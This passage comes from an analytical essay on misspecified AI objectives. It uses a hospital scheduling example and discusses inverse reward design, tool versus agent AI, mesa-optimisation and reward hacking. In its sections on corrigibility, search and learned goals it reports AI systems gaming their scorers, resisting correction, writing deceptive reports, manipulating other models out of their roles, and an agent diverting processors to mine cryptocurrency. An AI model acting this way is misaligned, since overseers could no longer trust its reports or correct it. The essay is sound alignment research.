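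The results were less favorable on BIG-Bench Hard, a varied set of reasoning problems that the network was not trained on. With 512 candidates, selecting by the reward model alone gave the right answer 1.7% of the time, and the combined rule did so 11.0% of the time. Ignoring the reward model and taking the answer with the smallest prediction error gave 22.1%. The combined rule's advantage over the reward model here came mostly from preferring typical answers, and including the reward score lowered accuracy.

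### Treating the objective as uncertain

All of these rules take S as given and limit how hard the program optimizes it. A designer can instead have the program treat S as evidence about what people want. Suppose the hospital's program assigns probability p to the managers having meant the recorded wait and 1 − p to their having meant V. The expected value of the clock policy is 55p − 10(1 − p), and that of telephone triage is 25p + 22(1 − p). The clock policy has the higher expected value when p exceeds 32/62, or about 0.52.

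A program that maximises expected value may therefore choose the clock policy even though it assigns a 48% probability to that policy hurting patients. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) explains that maximising the expected value over several possible objectives is the same as maximising their average, so the program behaves as though it were certain of a single, blended objective. For the uncertainty itself to affect the choice, the program needs a risk-averse rule, such as judging each policy by the objective on which it does worst. The worst-case values of the five policies are 0, 12, 18, 22 and −10, so this rule selects telephone triage, with a value of 22, for any p strictly between 0 and 1.

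In inverse reward design, the program infers p from the circumstances in which the designer wrote the score. A designer normally has certain situations in mind and picks a score that leads to good behaviour in them. The designer's choice therefore gives equal support to any other objective that would have produced the same behaviour in those situations. The hospital's managers had in mind a clinic where the clock starts on arrival. In such a clinic, the same policies do best on recorded waiting and real waiting, so if the program considered the two objectives equally likely before seeing the managers' choice of score, it should still do so afterwards. With p = 0.5, even a program that maximises expected value chooses triage, though only by 23.5 to 22.5.

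Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated grid where a robot has to reach a target and keep off the grass. The designer tries out the score on a map with only dirt, grass and targets. On the test map, 5% of the squares are lava, which the score doesn't account for. A robot that follows the score literally may drive straight through the lava. A robot that uses inverse reward design infers that the designer's choice of score gives no evidence about lava, because many possible objectives, including some that penalise lava heavily, would have led to the same behaviour on the first map. If the robot also plans for the worst case, it goes round the lava.

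It encountered lava less often than the literal robot, even when it received only raw sensor readings and had no label for lava. The task became much harder for all the methods when the score depended on a classifier that sorted each square into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier might mistake lava for a target. The approach also assumes that the true objective is among the possibilities the robot considers. The robot avoids anything unfamiliar, whether good or bad, so it would also avoid "a giant pot of gold".

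Worst-case planning has a less obvious weakness, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues discuss in their appendix. Adding a constant to one possible objective doesn't change which policy scores highest on it, but it can change the worst-case choice. Suppose the hospital records S as progress towards a target of saving 60 minutes, which lowers every score by 60. Telephone triage now has a worst-case value of −35, from S, and the clock policy has −10, from V. The worst-case rule selects the clock policy, although nobody's preferences have changed. To avoid this, a designer has to measure every objective from a common reference point, such as the value of leaving the schedule alone. In the grid experiment, the best reference was the average experience on the designer's original map, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected the right choice to depend on the situation.

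*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes the same kinds of options. A planner can avoid actions whose reward varies widely across the possible objectives, or it can maximise the worst case, either for each situation or for a whole course of action. With two equally likely objectives, penalising variation by subtracting one standard deviation from a policy's average value gives its worst-case value, so both approaches select telephone triage in the hospital.

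### Worst cases over many possible objectives

A program might have to consider far more than two possible objectives. If the hospital added one under which any change to the schedule did harm, a program using the worst-case rule would leave the schedule unchanged. The result depends heavily on which objectives the designer counts as possible, and a set that is too broad makes the program useless.

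*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* limits the set to true rewards that would have a given correlation with the proxy under ordinary behaviour, and looks for the policy whose worst result across that set is best. If the hospital managers know the average and spread of V under ordinary behaviour and its correlation of 0.78 with S, but not V itself, the best guarantee comes from selecting each policy with a probability proportional to its base share times its recorded minutes. The clock policy then has a 5% chance of being selected, and the average V is 15.8 minutes. The worst-case rule achieved 22 minutes when the set contained only S and V, so protecting against the broader set lowers the result by about 6 minutes.

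The worst-case method is closely related to the χ² penalty, and the paper compares the two on traffic control, pandemic policy, glucose monitoring, a game about watering tomatoes and language-model training. The worst-case method had better worst-case results and remained competitive on the true reward. This comparison somewhat favours the worst-case method, which was built to withstand those same worst cases at the same assumed correlation. In a more informative test, on traffic and the pandemic, the researchers drew 1,000 possible true rewards at each of several correlations without retraining the policies. The worst-case method had the highest average and the lowest variance over a wide range of correlations.

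The researchers also tried to make the method less cautious by assuming that the true reward was a weighted sum of known features. This did better when the features were right but lost its advantage when the true reward depended on features missing from training. The assumed correlation remains a weak point because there is no principled way to set it. The researchers tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case result.

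### Scoring tampering by the current objective

Tom Everitt and his co-authors have studied a different approach for policies that interfere with the score itself. The program predicts what will happen under each policy and scores those events with its current objective, even if the policy would change the objective later. It can then still select the highest-scoring policy.

The hospital program's choice depends on what it predicts. One version predicts the figure that the hospital's records will show, which is 55 minutes lower under the clock policy. Another predicts when patients will arrive and when staff will call them in, then applies today's formula to those times. That formula starts the clock on arrival, so the clock policy scores 0 and the program selects telephone triage. Nobody had to anticipate the clock policy, because the same rule gives no credit for any policy whose only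 benefit comes from rewriting the formula.

The rule protects the formula but not the information that goes into it. Suppose the formula reads arrival times from a card scanner at reception. A policy that has staff scan the cards just before calling patients in would cut the recorded wait by 55 minutes without changing the formula, just as a robot can close its cameras without altering its reward function. The rule also doesn't help if the formula was wrong from the start. If the formula ignores patients who give up and go home, a policy that shortens waits by driving patients away still gets full credit.

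This approach can also give a program a reason to resist correction. Suppose the managers plan to replace the recorded wait with a survey of patients, and the program predicts that it would then choose the evening clinic over telephone triage. That choice is 5 minutes worse by its current objective, so a plan that included talking the managers out of the survey would score higher than one that did not. A designer can remove this incentive by having the program plan as though it will always follow its current objective, whatever the managers do. The program then predicts no loss from the change and has no reason to prevent it, but its plans rest on a false prediction about its own later choices.

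## How the question differs from whether the AI is a tool or an agent

The hospital could keep its maximiser but have it print a recommendation instead of acting, and the managers would decide whether to follow it. In 2012, Karnofsky described a program that displays the best action instead of executing it, and argued that the Singularity Institute (MIRI's former name) had neglected this option. The LessWrong post *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces his argument.

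Karnofsky describes tools and agents as programs with two instructions each. Both first calculate which action would maximise some parameter P, given a fixed set of data. An agent then executes that action, while a tool summarises the calculation for its user, including the action, its probable results and other actions that score well.

In the hospital, P is S, the recorded minutes saved. The first instruction returns the clock policy in both programs, so the tool and the agent have each selected a policy before they differ. Karnofsky doesn't dispute this. He accepts that a tool may misinterpret a question and rank the wrong option first, but he sees no reason for it to trick its user about the result.

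Whether a system is a tool or an agent is a separate question from whether its objective matches what people want. Some tools have objectives that match and some don't, and the same is true of agents.

| | Objective close to the intended one | Objective far from the intended one |
|---|---|---|
| Tool (reports the policy) | Google Maps displays a quick route | A timetabling program sends every student through the cafeteria |
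| Agent (carries it out) | A car's computer adjusts the fuel mixture | A robot arm flips a block over instead of stacking it |

The fuel mixture example comes from Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, which also lists factory robots and trading programs among software that acts without a person approving each action. The school could catch the fault in its timetable by reading it before term began, whereas the arm had already flipped the block by the time anyone could catch its fault.

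### Search programs that exploited their scorers

AlphaEvolve, a search system from Google DeepMind, shows that a program can exploit its score even if it only returns solutions. A language model writes variations on existing programs, an evaluator runs and scores each one, and the better scorers become the starting point for the next round. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues applied it to 67 mathematical problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). They call the system a "coding agent", but on most of these problems it only searches for a mathematical object, such as an arrangement of points, and gives it to the mathematicians. They still observed a "cheating phenomenon", in which the search found loopholes in the set-up instead of genuine solutions.

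One cause was what Georgiev and colleagues call a leaky verifier, a scorer that checks only an approximation of the real condition. Suppose a problem requires a function that is never negative, but the scorer checks only whole numbers to save time. The function (x − 0.25)(x − 0.75) passes this check but equals −0.0625 at x = 0.5. If functions that dip below zero between the checkpoints earn higher scores, a strong search will tend to return one. The researchers closed some such gaps in advance. In a problem about points in the plane, they gave a score of minus infinity to any arrangement too crowded for the computer's arithmetic to handle reliably.

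Another of their problems clearly shows the difference between the instructions and the score. The task is to find the smallest number of rectangular tiles that will cover an n × n grid while leaving exactly one square uncovered in each row and column. In the prompt, the researchers asked for a method that worked for every n, but they scored the programs only on perfect squares, such as 4, 9 and 16. One resulting program was optimal for perfect squares and inconsistent for other values. Georgiev and colleagues don't call this cheating, since they had chosen the test. But the programs were still selected by their scores, even though the prompt stated the intended objective.

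Bérczi (2026), in *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic*, ran into a similar problem. He was studying a procedure that repeatedly modifies a geometric shape to remove its singular points, where the shape crosses itself or comes to a sharp corner. To prove that such a procedure always finishes, mathematicians look for a ranking function, a measure of the shape that keeps falling but cannot fall forever. In the first few runs, AlphaEvolve found functions that exploited clues to how long the procedure had been running, such as the number of extra pieces it had added to the shape. A function based on such a count can fall at every step without measuring the singular points.

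Bérczi responded by restricting what the functions could read and by requiring identical inputs to give identical outputs. He also plotted the rankings and logged their failures, which helped him see when a perfect score came from weak tests or a defective scoring system. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) makes this part of the mathematician's job, along with interpreting what the search returns and supplying the proofs. These searches did no harm because people examined the output before relying on it. A tool's safety therefore depends on how well people can examine its output.

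### The reader as a second selector

With a tool, the hospital has two selectors. The program ranks the policies by S, and the manager takes the first one that seems acceptable. The manager can take V into account only as far as the report makes it visible. If the manager reads only "recorded wait falls by 55 minutes", they will approve the clock policy, since nothing else on the list comes close. If they read that the program would start the clock when staff call the patient in, they will reject that policy and move on to telephone triage.

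Even a fairly careless manager is useful. If the manager catches the clock trick with probability c and then chooses triage, the average V is 22c − 10(1 − c), which is above zero when c exceeds about 31%. An agent with the same score would carry out the clock policy every time, for a V of −10. This is a good argument for tools, and it doesn't require the program to understand or share the manager's aims.

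The calculation assumes the list contains only one bad policy. Armstrong, replying to Karnofsky in *Tools versus agents*, expects a very capable program to produce many. Asked to prevent human suffering, it might list dozens of ways to kill or lobotomise everyone before it reached anything acceptable. If ten versions of the clock trick rank above triage and the manager has an independent 90% chance of catching each one, the manager reaches triage only 35% of the time. The real figure would probably be higher, because someone who has understood the trick once should recognise it again. Armstrong also sees value in a bad list, because people can use it to find what is wrong with the objective and correct it before running the program again.

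Armstrong is more worried about plans that people can't evaluate. An efficient plan to kill everyone might list only steps such as funding a laboratory, emailing a politician and typing a sequence of commands, so the reader would depend on the program's summary to know what the plan would do. The designer then has to define a good summary, which he thinks is almost as hard as defining a good outcome. If the definition is that people in the future will agree the summary was good, a plan that rewires people's minds until they agree would satisfy it. People also can't train the program by comparing summaries of real plans, because they don't know what the summaries leave out. They could train it on toy problems, but its accuracy there might not carry over to plans that affect the whole future.

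Yudkowsky also thinks reporting is a hard problem in itself. The chess computer Deep Blue could recommend a pawn move, but its full reason was a tree of billions of possible continuations. A designer might therefore add a term to the score for how well the user understands the plan. The program could then raise its score by changing what the user believes. If the term rewards accurate beliefs, the program may favour a gloomy forecast that comes true because the user hears it and gives up. If the score rewards only good outcomes, a false report can score higher than an honest one by leading to a better outcome.

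### Scoring the policy or scoring the report

Much of the dispute between Karnofsky and his critics depends on what the program predicts when it scores an option. A commenter on Karnofsky's argument pointed out that his prediction function could answer either of two questions. It could predict what would happen if people carried out the action, or what would happen if the program displayed it. The difference is easy to miss, but in the hospital it can determine which policy comes first. These figures are invented:

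| Report | Chance that managers approve | Minutes saved if carried out | Expected minutes from showing the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock policy, described in full | 5% | 55 | 2.75 |
| Clock policy, described as better measurement | 80% | 55 | 44 |
| Telephone triage, described in full | 90% | 25 | 22.5 |

A program that scores policies as if people had already agreed to them puts the clock policy first, but the misleading description doesn't raise that policy's score. A program that scores reports by their consequences selects the misleading description, because it leads to the most recorded minutes. If the hospital keeps the second way of scoring but requires a full description of every policy, triage comes first. Taking the managers' reaction into account therefore helps them when the program can't choose its wording and harms them when it can. A comment under *Tools versus agents*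 anticipated both effects, suggesting that the need for approval might push the program towards deceptive plans or might remove plans that people would never accept.

Armstrong's argument about plans designed for acceptance assumes that the program scores consequences, including people's reactions. He imagines a plan that begins by killing Abdul, then Beatrice, then Claude. An agent could simply start carrying it out, but a tool's users would become suspicious after the first few deaths and stop, so the plan would achieve little and score badly. Plans score well if people can't stop them once they have begun, or won't want to until it is too late. Armstrong infers that asking for effective plans amounts to asking for seductive ones. He thinks a tool is slightly safer than an agent, "but not by much".

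A commenter on Karnofsky's side objected that a tool only has to report correctly which plans would give P a high value, not produce output that raises P. The objection is sound for Karnofsky's program, which never compares two wordings of its report by their effect on the user. Armstrong's conclusion that a tool "will be driven to trick us" is therefore too strong for this design, although it fits any design whose score depends on how people react to the report.

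In a small example, AlphaEvolve's search optimised wording for its effect on a reader. Georgiev and colleagues gave it a logic puzzle with three guards and three doors, with prizes of $0, $100 and $110 behind the doors. AlphaEvolve had to write a program to ask the guards two yes-or-no questions and then open a door. Cheap language models played the guards, and the score was the average prize over all 36 arrangements of guards and doors. The search soon found questions that would guarantee $110 if every guard followed the rules. These questions earned only $83 on average, because the models couldn't reliably follow the convoluted logic.

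Clearer phrasing raised the average to $94. The search then tried questions that manipulated the models into abandoning their roles, and one of these earned the full $110. These programs interacted with other models, so they did more than report solutions. But the search had no separate aim of deceiving anyone. It scored each text by how a reader responded to it and selected the one that produced the most profitable response.

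### Siren worlds

Even a careful inspector may miss a harmful outcome if the search is optimising for the inspector's approval. In *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search*, Armstrong first imagines a malicious AI whose only freedom is to choose which possible futures people inspect. The AI designs a "siren world", which looks irresistibly attractive but hides its suffering at a level of detail the inspector will never reach. A whole future is much more complicated than any list of checks, so the AI has plenty of room to hide things.

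Armstrong then considers a search with no malicious AI. If siren worlds are possible, a search through every possible world will find them. He concedes they might be rarer than truly good worlds, because hiding suffering takes extra machinery. But a search for the world that best passes inspection also favours what he calls marketing worlds, which are optimised to look good but need not hide anything terrible. A truly good world is at a disadvantage because its people would not spend their lives proving their happiness to a possible observer. Adding checks changes which worlds rank highest, but the search then optimises for passing all the checks together.

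One reader objected that nobody can simulate whole universes, so there is nothing to inspect. Armstrong answered that an AI might simulate only the consequences of its own proposal and ask a person for a quick verdict, which would raise the same problem.

His remedies are to limit the search or to accept something less than the highest-rated result. People could choose at random among worlds they found acceptable, or take the first acceptable one. They could also consider only the outcomes of 25 realistic yes-or-no decisions, which gives about 33 million possible futures. He thinks that is few enough to make a marketing world unlikely, provided none of the decisions involves switching on an AI that itself optimises for passing the inspection.

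Karnofsky's program ranks policies by S, so its search isn't aimed at the reader's approval. But its users could accidentally start selecting for approval themselves. Karnofsky counts it as an advantage of Google Maps that someone who dislikes a route can change the settings and ask again. If the hospital's managers changed the program's settings fifty times and kept whichever plan read best, they and the program would together be selecting for plans that read well. The program would still report every policy exactly as its display step required, but the managers' choice would favour plans whose faults didn't show up in a report.

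### How transparent tools are

Some of Armstrong's readers thought he had attacked a kind of tool that nobody was proposing. One suspected that Karnofsky meant a more transparent and less powerful tool, and noted that many AI systems of the time stored their knowledge in a form people could read. Another gave the example of a spam filter. Its individual settings mean little to a person, but its makers know how the method works and what to adjust when it fails.

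A third commenter replied that nearly every other method then in use was harder to understand than such a filter, and that someone who wanted slightly better accuracy would naturally turn to a less transparent one. This reply has become stronger since large neural networks became the dominant method. LawZero's *Goals Without Authors* likens making a language model to training an animal rather than to writing software to a specification. LawZero is developing a different kind of AI, so it has an interest in stressing this weakness, but few researchers would dispute that such networks are hard to interpret.

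A person can check an answer without understanding the system that produced it. Bérczi could read a ranking function as a short piece of code and test it on new shapes. When one scored perfectly on 71 test cases, he found a counterexample to a conjecture based on it and enlarged the test set to 100. Yudkowsky's example of a DNA sequence that supposedly encodes a cure for cancer is much harder to check, because a person can't tell from reading it whether the resulting protein will fold as the program predicts. The protection a tool offers therefore depends heavily on whether people can test its answers without relying on the tool's explanations.

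### Where acting makes a difference

The engineer Eric Drexler divided AI systems into problem solvers, such as calculators; advisors, such as route planners; and actors, which operate autonomously. Armstrong rejected this division as a test of safety, but it is relevant to his questions about whether pernicious policies exist and whether the AI can test them.

An actor has a wider range of harmful policies available to it than an advisor. If the planning program controlled the hospital's booking system, it could move the start of the clock, cancel appointments that were likely to run late or turn patients away whenever the queue grew. As an advisor, it could do these things only through the managers, who might refuse. An actor can also test its policies more easily. The program could start the clock a minute later for one afternoon and read the new average the next day, so it might find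 this policy by trial and error even if its predictions were too poor to identify it in advance. An advisor that plans from fixed data gets no such feedback.

Karnofsky makes a similar point when he answers the worry that a program might do something dangerous to collect data. His tool takes its data as given and can report what further data would help and why. People could then grant it more freedom in one area at a time, after seeing that its proposals there were sound. This limits what the program can do while people are still learning how it behaves.

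But the labels are only a rough guide to how much a system can do. An advisor that receives a reward after every answer can test policies on the people who ask the questions, as in Armstrong's example of the translation program. A reader of *Tools versus agents* proposed an AI whose goal is to prove mathematical statements as fast as possible. It would know only the axioms, the statement, its own code and an idealised computer, and would return to its initial state after each problem. The reader classed it as an agent, yet it would know far less about how to manipulate people than an advisor that had studied them. Another commenter replied that these restrictions would also limit its usefulness, and that giving it detailed knowledge about humans would make it dangerous again.

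### The pressure to let tools act

A hospital that starts with an advisor may end up with an agent. Armstrong argues in *Tools want to become agents*, a short post from 2014, that the program may recommend this change. A good plan makes the best use of the available resources, which include a very capable AI. For many goals, the highest-scoring plan might therefore be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. The plan could also do this indirectly, by having people constantly consult the tool and follow its advice.

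One commenter objected that a tool told to do a specific, finite task and then stop would have no reason to create an agent that carried on. The commenter added that Google Maps doesn't send you to Timbuktu when you ask for the way to Tunbridge Wells. Another replied that "suggest a plan and stop" limits what the program does, not what its plan contains. Both points are correct. A route planner searches only over routes, so it can't recommend that it be given control of anything. The hospital's planner could do so if its list of policies included "let the program run the schedule". That policy would score about as high as the clock trick, since the program would then use the trick.

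People also have reasons of their own to remove the reader. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern argues that the human check becomes a bigger drawback as the AI improves. If a person accounts for half the time a trading system takes to reach a decision, even an infinitely fast program can only double the system's speed. Competitors who remove the person can go faster. The person may also stop adding anything useful. In "advanced chess", where a person and a program play as a team, Gwern reports that by around 2007 teams were increasingly winning because the opposing human made a mistake, sometimes one as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

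The check can weaken even if the person stays. Gwern expects users to examine a tool's answers less as they come to trust it. At first, the hospital's manager might catch the clock trick 90% of the time, which gives an average V of 18.8 minutes. If months of good advice lowered that rate to 50%, the average would be 6, and at 20% it would be −3.6, worse than leaving the schedule alone. The system would still be a tool by Karnofsky's definition.

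Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent as well as faster, because they can choose what data to collect, which parts of a problem to spend computation on and even how to train themselves. In the essay's "trivial proof", an agent can always match a tool by taking no action except to communicate, and it can do better whenever acting helps. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when to refrain from acting, and it compares the two only by how well they achieve their objective. If the objective is faulty, an agent may achieve the wrong thing more thoroughly, so the argument gives a reason why people might prefer agents but doesn't show that people would be better off with them. Gwern allows that regulation and fear of disasters could slow the shift to agents, but expects the pressure for it to persist.

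### Agency that nobody designed

One writer on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, argued that danger comes from good search even when the system has no aims of its own. In the writer's story, a researcher asks a language model how to get a lot of paperclips by the next day, and it suggests buying them online. When the researcher asks for something more creative, the model writes a short program that would repeatedly ask a language model for ideas and carry them out. It writes this program because it has been optimised to give good answers and a program that acts is a good answer, not because it has a hidden aim of becoming an agent.

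If the researcher runs the program, it might crash or place some annoying orders, or it might improve itself until nobody can stop it. A critic complained that the writer had started from an intuition, built elaborate explanations around it and presented them as an argument. The critic also said that agency and optimisation power are clearly not independent. The complaint about method is fair, because the story assumes a model capable enough to start the runaway process without showing that such a model exists. The story still clearly illustrates a tool selecting a policy that creates an agent. It also includes a version in which the researcher reads the code, doesn't run it and comes to no harm, which supports Karnofsky's view that the person in the middle matters.

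LawZero is concerned with "implicit" agency, which is goal-directed behaviour that nobody specified. It calls agency "explicit" when designers run a model in a loop with instructions to keep acting until a task is done. LawZero traces implicit agency to two stages of training. The model first learns to predict text written by people, many of whom are pursuing goals, so it learns to imitate goal-directed behaviour, both good and bad. Reinforcement learning then rewards successful strategies, which makes the model behave more like a coherent agent.

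LawZero cites, as one example, a report from researchers at the technology company Alibaba that one of their AI agents had opened a connection to an outside address and diverted the company's processors to mining cryptocurrency. This is evidence of behaviour the designers had not asked for, but the system was already able to act, so it doesn't show what a model that could only answer questions would do. LawZero's claim that implicit agency is the common root cause of such cases remains a hypothesis, and LawZero acknowledges that other researchers explain them differently, for example as a failure to give models a reliable sense of morality.

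If the hypothesis is right, it weakens Karnofsky's case on the second instruction. A model that had picked up goals in training might word its reports to serve those goals, even if nobody had told it to score reports by their effects. LawZero's proposed alternative, Scientist AI, is close to what Karnofsky wanted from a tool. Its developers would train its core to estimate whether statements are true, rather than to imitate or please people. The essay explains the idea but doesn't test it.

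Karnofsky limited his claim to systems in which programmers can separate the calculation from what follows it. He thought this was true of most or all software at the time, but he accepted that some routes to advanced AI, such as copying a human brain without understanding it, might make that separation impossible. In his program, one line compares the scores and another prints the result. A language model uses the same trained network to choose an answer and to describe it, and its developers wrote no separate line for either.

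## Where the choice is made in a system that was trained

A neural network trained by reinforcement learning has no line of code that compares the scores of policies. Its developers define the score and write a training procedure, which adjusts the network's parameters until its behaviour scores well. Training selects parameters by keeping the changes that raise the score, and the finished network then selects actions using whatever those parameters compute. The score directly controls only the selection of parameters.

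### One shortcut, from first trial to habit

Suppose the hospital trains a network to propose schedule changes. The network starts by imitating the managers, so it proposes the clock policy about once in a hundred tries. In each round of training, it makes a proposal, a simulator calculates the recorded minutes saved, and the training procedure compares the result with the average, initially 10.7 minutes. The clock policy saves 55 recorded minutes, about 44 more than the average, so when the network proposes it, the procedure changes the parameters to make that proposal more likely in similar situations. The network does not have to predict the 55 minutes, or even represent a score, for this to happen.

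Over many rounds, the clock policy can become the network's usual proposal. The hospital then ends the training, fixes the parameters and starts using the network. The network reads the current schedule and proposes the clock policy, but nothing computes 55 or compares it with 25. That comparison happened during training, and only the resulting tendency to propose the policy remains. In Armstrong's terms, the network found the policy by chance and the training procedure tested it.

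Training may also stop before it reaches the highest-scoring policy. In a simple version of the procedure, each policy has a weight that determines how likely it is. Each round changes this weight, on average, in proportion to the policy's current probability times its margin over the average score. For telephone triage this is 14% of about 14 minutes, or 2.0, and for the clock policy it is 1% of 44 minutes, or 0.44, so the first rounds raise triage's weight more than four times as much as the clock policy's. If we follow these average changes forward, triage grows to 90% of proposals while the clock policy shrinks from 1% to about 0.6%. The clock policy still beats the new average by about 30 minutes whenever the network tries it, so it eventually takes over, but only much later.

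If a hospital stopped training early, its network would nearly always propose triage, even though S ranks the clock policy first. A maximiser with the same S and the same five policies would choose the clock policy immediately.

### Learned objectives

The trained network may not have an objective. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, distinguish what a system is optimised to do from what it optimises for. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because a designer searched for something that would, but the cap does no searching. The paper calls a system an optimiser only if it searches internally for outputs or plans that score high on an objective represented inside it. Most image classifiers are not optimisers in this sense, although training has optimised them heavily. Behaviour alone does not show whether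 a network is an optimiser, because the definition concerns the algorithm the network runs.

Training could nevertheless produce a network that does search in this way. "Risks from Learned Optimization" calls such a network a mesa-optimiser, from the Greek for "below". Its mesa-objective is whatever its search uses to rank the options. The base objective is the one used in training, S. After training, the network's output no longer depends on the base objective. The network does well on S in familiar situations because training selected it for that, but in new situations it follows the mesa-objective.

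Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that learns to find the door in a series of mazes. Every door in training is red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. In a maze with a blue door and other objects that are red, the agent may go to the door, or it may navigate just as skilfully to a red object. The researchers call the task of matching the mesa-objective to the base objective "inner alignment", and that of matching the base objective to the designers' intentions "outer alignment". The clock policy's high score is an outer alignment problem.

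One gap can sometimes offset the other. Suppose the hospital's simulator always started the clock on arrival and gave the network no way to change it. A network that had learned to lower the recorded average would then get the same score as one that had learned to shorten real waiting. If the hospital later gave both networks access to the clock setting, the first would choose the clock policy and the second would choose triage. Patients would be better off with the second network because it failed to learn S. But the hospital can't count on getting that network, because nothing in the training favoured real waiting over the recorded average.

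Experiments with small networks have produced learned goals of this kind. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2024) describes an agent that was rewarded for opening boxes, each of which used up a key. Boxes outnumbered keys during training, so collecting every key was always worthwhile. When the researchers made keys outnumber boxes, the agent still collected more keys than it could use. It remained good at collecting them, so the failure was in its goal. The paper adds that a better model of the world can make this kind of failure worse, because the system then plans more effectively towards the wrong goal.

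Their definition of a goal is looser than that of a mesa-objective. A network has an internally represented goal if it represents possible outcomes, predicts which plans lead to them, and consistently uses those predictions to bring about some favoured outcomes. They say it is an open question how far existing networks do this. Hubinger and colleagues assume that internal search is enough to produce a coherent objective, but acknowledge that it may be neither necessary nor sufficient.

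### Whether reward becomes the goal

One possible learned goal is the reward itself. In his 2022 essay "Reward is not the optimization target", the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that people were wrong to expect this by default. He was discussing policy-gradient methods, which include the hospital's training procedure. In these methods, reward changes the parameters to strengthen whatever computations led to it. If a robot is rewarded each time it puts rubbish in a bin, training strengthens its ability to recognise rubbish and its tendency to pick it up. The robot may later learn that a button delivers the reward, but it has no reason to press the button unless training has already strengthened decisions that aim at reward.

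Turner calls a system a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. A common argument is that training will produce such systems because it selects for high reward. Turner replies that training selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal in a maze is the only red object, selecting for reward also selects for reaching the goal and for reaching red things. He also points to evolution, which selected for genetic fitness but produced people who mostly care about other things.

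Theorems guarantee that some learning algorithms end up with the policy that earns the most reward. Turner objects that these theorems assume the system explores everything. A person who learned that way would eventually cross the world to take a very rewarding drug, but a real learner can avoid ever trying it. The hospital example partly supports him, because reward could not strengthen the clock policy if the network never proposed it in training. But a single accidental proposal could start the network learning the policy, even if reward was not its goal.

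The writer Gwern disagreed with Turner. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted on LessWrong, reports Gwern's view that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms, and asks for proofs or experiments that would show which algorithms this is true of. One objection to Turner's claim is that it covers only a narrow class of learning systems, which does not include language models. Another is that even within this class, a simple outer algorithm can produce a network that runs a more sophisticated learning algorithm of its own, and this inner algorithm may plan for reward. Hubinger and colleagues' account also allows for this, since a mesa-objective can be the reward, but the possibility alone does not establish how often it happens.

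Turner later withdrew one of his arguments. He had reasoned that a system early in training would not yet have learned about reward, so training could not strengthen thoughts about it. In 2025 he wrote that he had overlooked language models, which learn about reward from text before reinforcement learning begins. He now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary training won't produce it spontaneously.

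In *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, he also argues that reports of reward hacking do not refute him, because specification gaming is different from pursuing the reward signal for its own sake. A model that writes the expected test answers into its code is gaming the specification but may not be pursuing reward. One reader doubted that the distinction was natural, since some cases seem to fit both descriptions. The clock policy harms the hospital's patients whether the network proposes it from habit or to raise the score, but the motive affects what the network will do next. If the hospital locked the clock, a network that pursues the score would look for new tricks.

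### Agents that search for highly rated plans

In two further essays from 2022, Turner criticised a design in which an "actor" proposes plans to get the highest grade from a "grader" that evaluates them. He compared a child who cares about working hard with one who cares about doing whatever his mother would judge to be hard work. They behave alike at first. As the second child becomes cleverer, he finds flaws in his mother's judgement and exploits them, because her judgement is all he cares about. The first child has no reason to look for those flaws.

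Turner objects to a finished system that seeks high grades for its plans, not to the use of grades in training. A developer who rewards a system whenever it touches a diamond, for example, may end up with a system that seeks diamonds. He thinks a smarter grader won't fix the design he objects to, and he is about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that can withstand an actor of similar intelligence. He also doubts that satisficing or quantilising would help much.

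As an alternative, Turner describes a system that considers a few plans and carries out a good one, much as people do. A critic replied that considering only two or three plans does not make a system safe, because something has to generate those plans. The hospital's figures support the critic, because considering few proposals gives little protection if training has already selected for the harmful policy. If the network draws three proposals from the managers' original distribution and takes the highest-scoring one, it selects the clock policy 3% of the time. If training has already raised the clock policy to half of all proposals, the network selects it 87.5% of the time.

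The critic also argued that a flawed evaluator causes problems when developers use it to instil values during training, so a fair comparison has to examine both designs. Turner identifies an extra danger in a system that keeps searching for the evaluator's mistakes after training, but does not show that training with the same evaluator would produce the values its developers wanted.

### The assumption that training succeeds

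Textbooks often describe a reinforcement-learning agent as having the goal of maximising its expected reward. Maier and colleagues call the broader belief behind this the Objective Satisfaction Assumption. It holds that the trained model is a solution to the learning problem its developers set, taken over all the situations it will meet in the real world. They argue that this almost certainly fails for three reasons:

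- The network may be unable to represent the best possible behaviour, however long training lasts (approximation error).
- Training uses a limited sample of situations, which differs from the world the system will work in (estimation error).
- The procedure stops before it finds the best parameters for that sample (optimisation error).

The hospital network that stopped at triage has an optimisation error. The agent that learned to seek red objects has an estimation error, because its training sample contained no blue doors. Maier and colleagues consider estimation error more consequential, since a different sample changes the objective that training optimises. Their example is a vision model that learned to associate insects with leafy backgrounds, and so may fail to recognise an insect elsewhere.

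The three errors show that we can't infer that a system maximises S just because training rewarded S. But maximising S is a very strict standard. A single misclassified image is enough to fail it, so a system can fail it and still do almost exactly what S rewards. To predict a harmful choice, we would also need to know how the system departs from S, and we can't learn that from the three errors.

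*AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025) lists goals that a trained system might pursue instead. It concerns Agent-3, an imagined AI from the scenario *AI 2027* that can do the work of a research engineer. Kokotajlo and two colleagues, listed as Thomas and Eli, each estimated how likely various kinds of goal were to feature prominently in Agent-3's behaviour. The estimates add up to more than 100% because several kinds of goal can be prominent at once.

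| Possible goal | Kokotajlo | Thomas | Eli |
|---|---|---|---|
| The written specification | 25% | 5% | 40% |
| What the developers intended | 15% | 30% | 40% |
| An unintended version of either | 70% | 40% | 50% |
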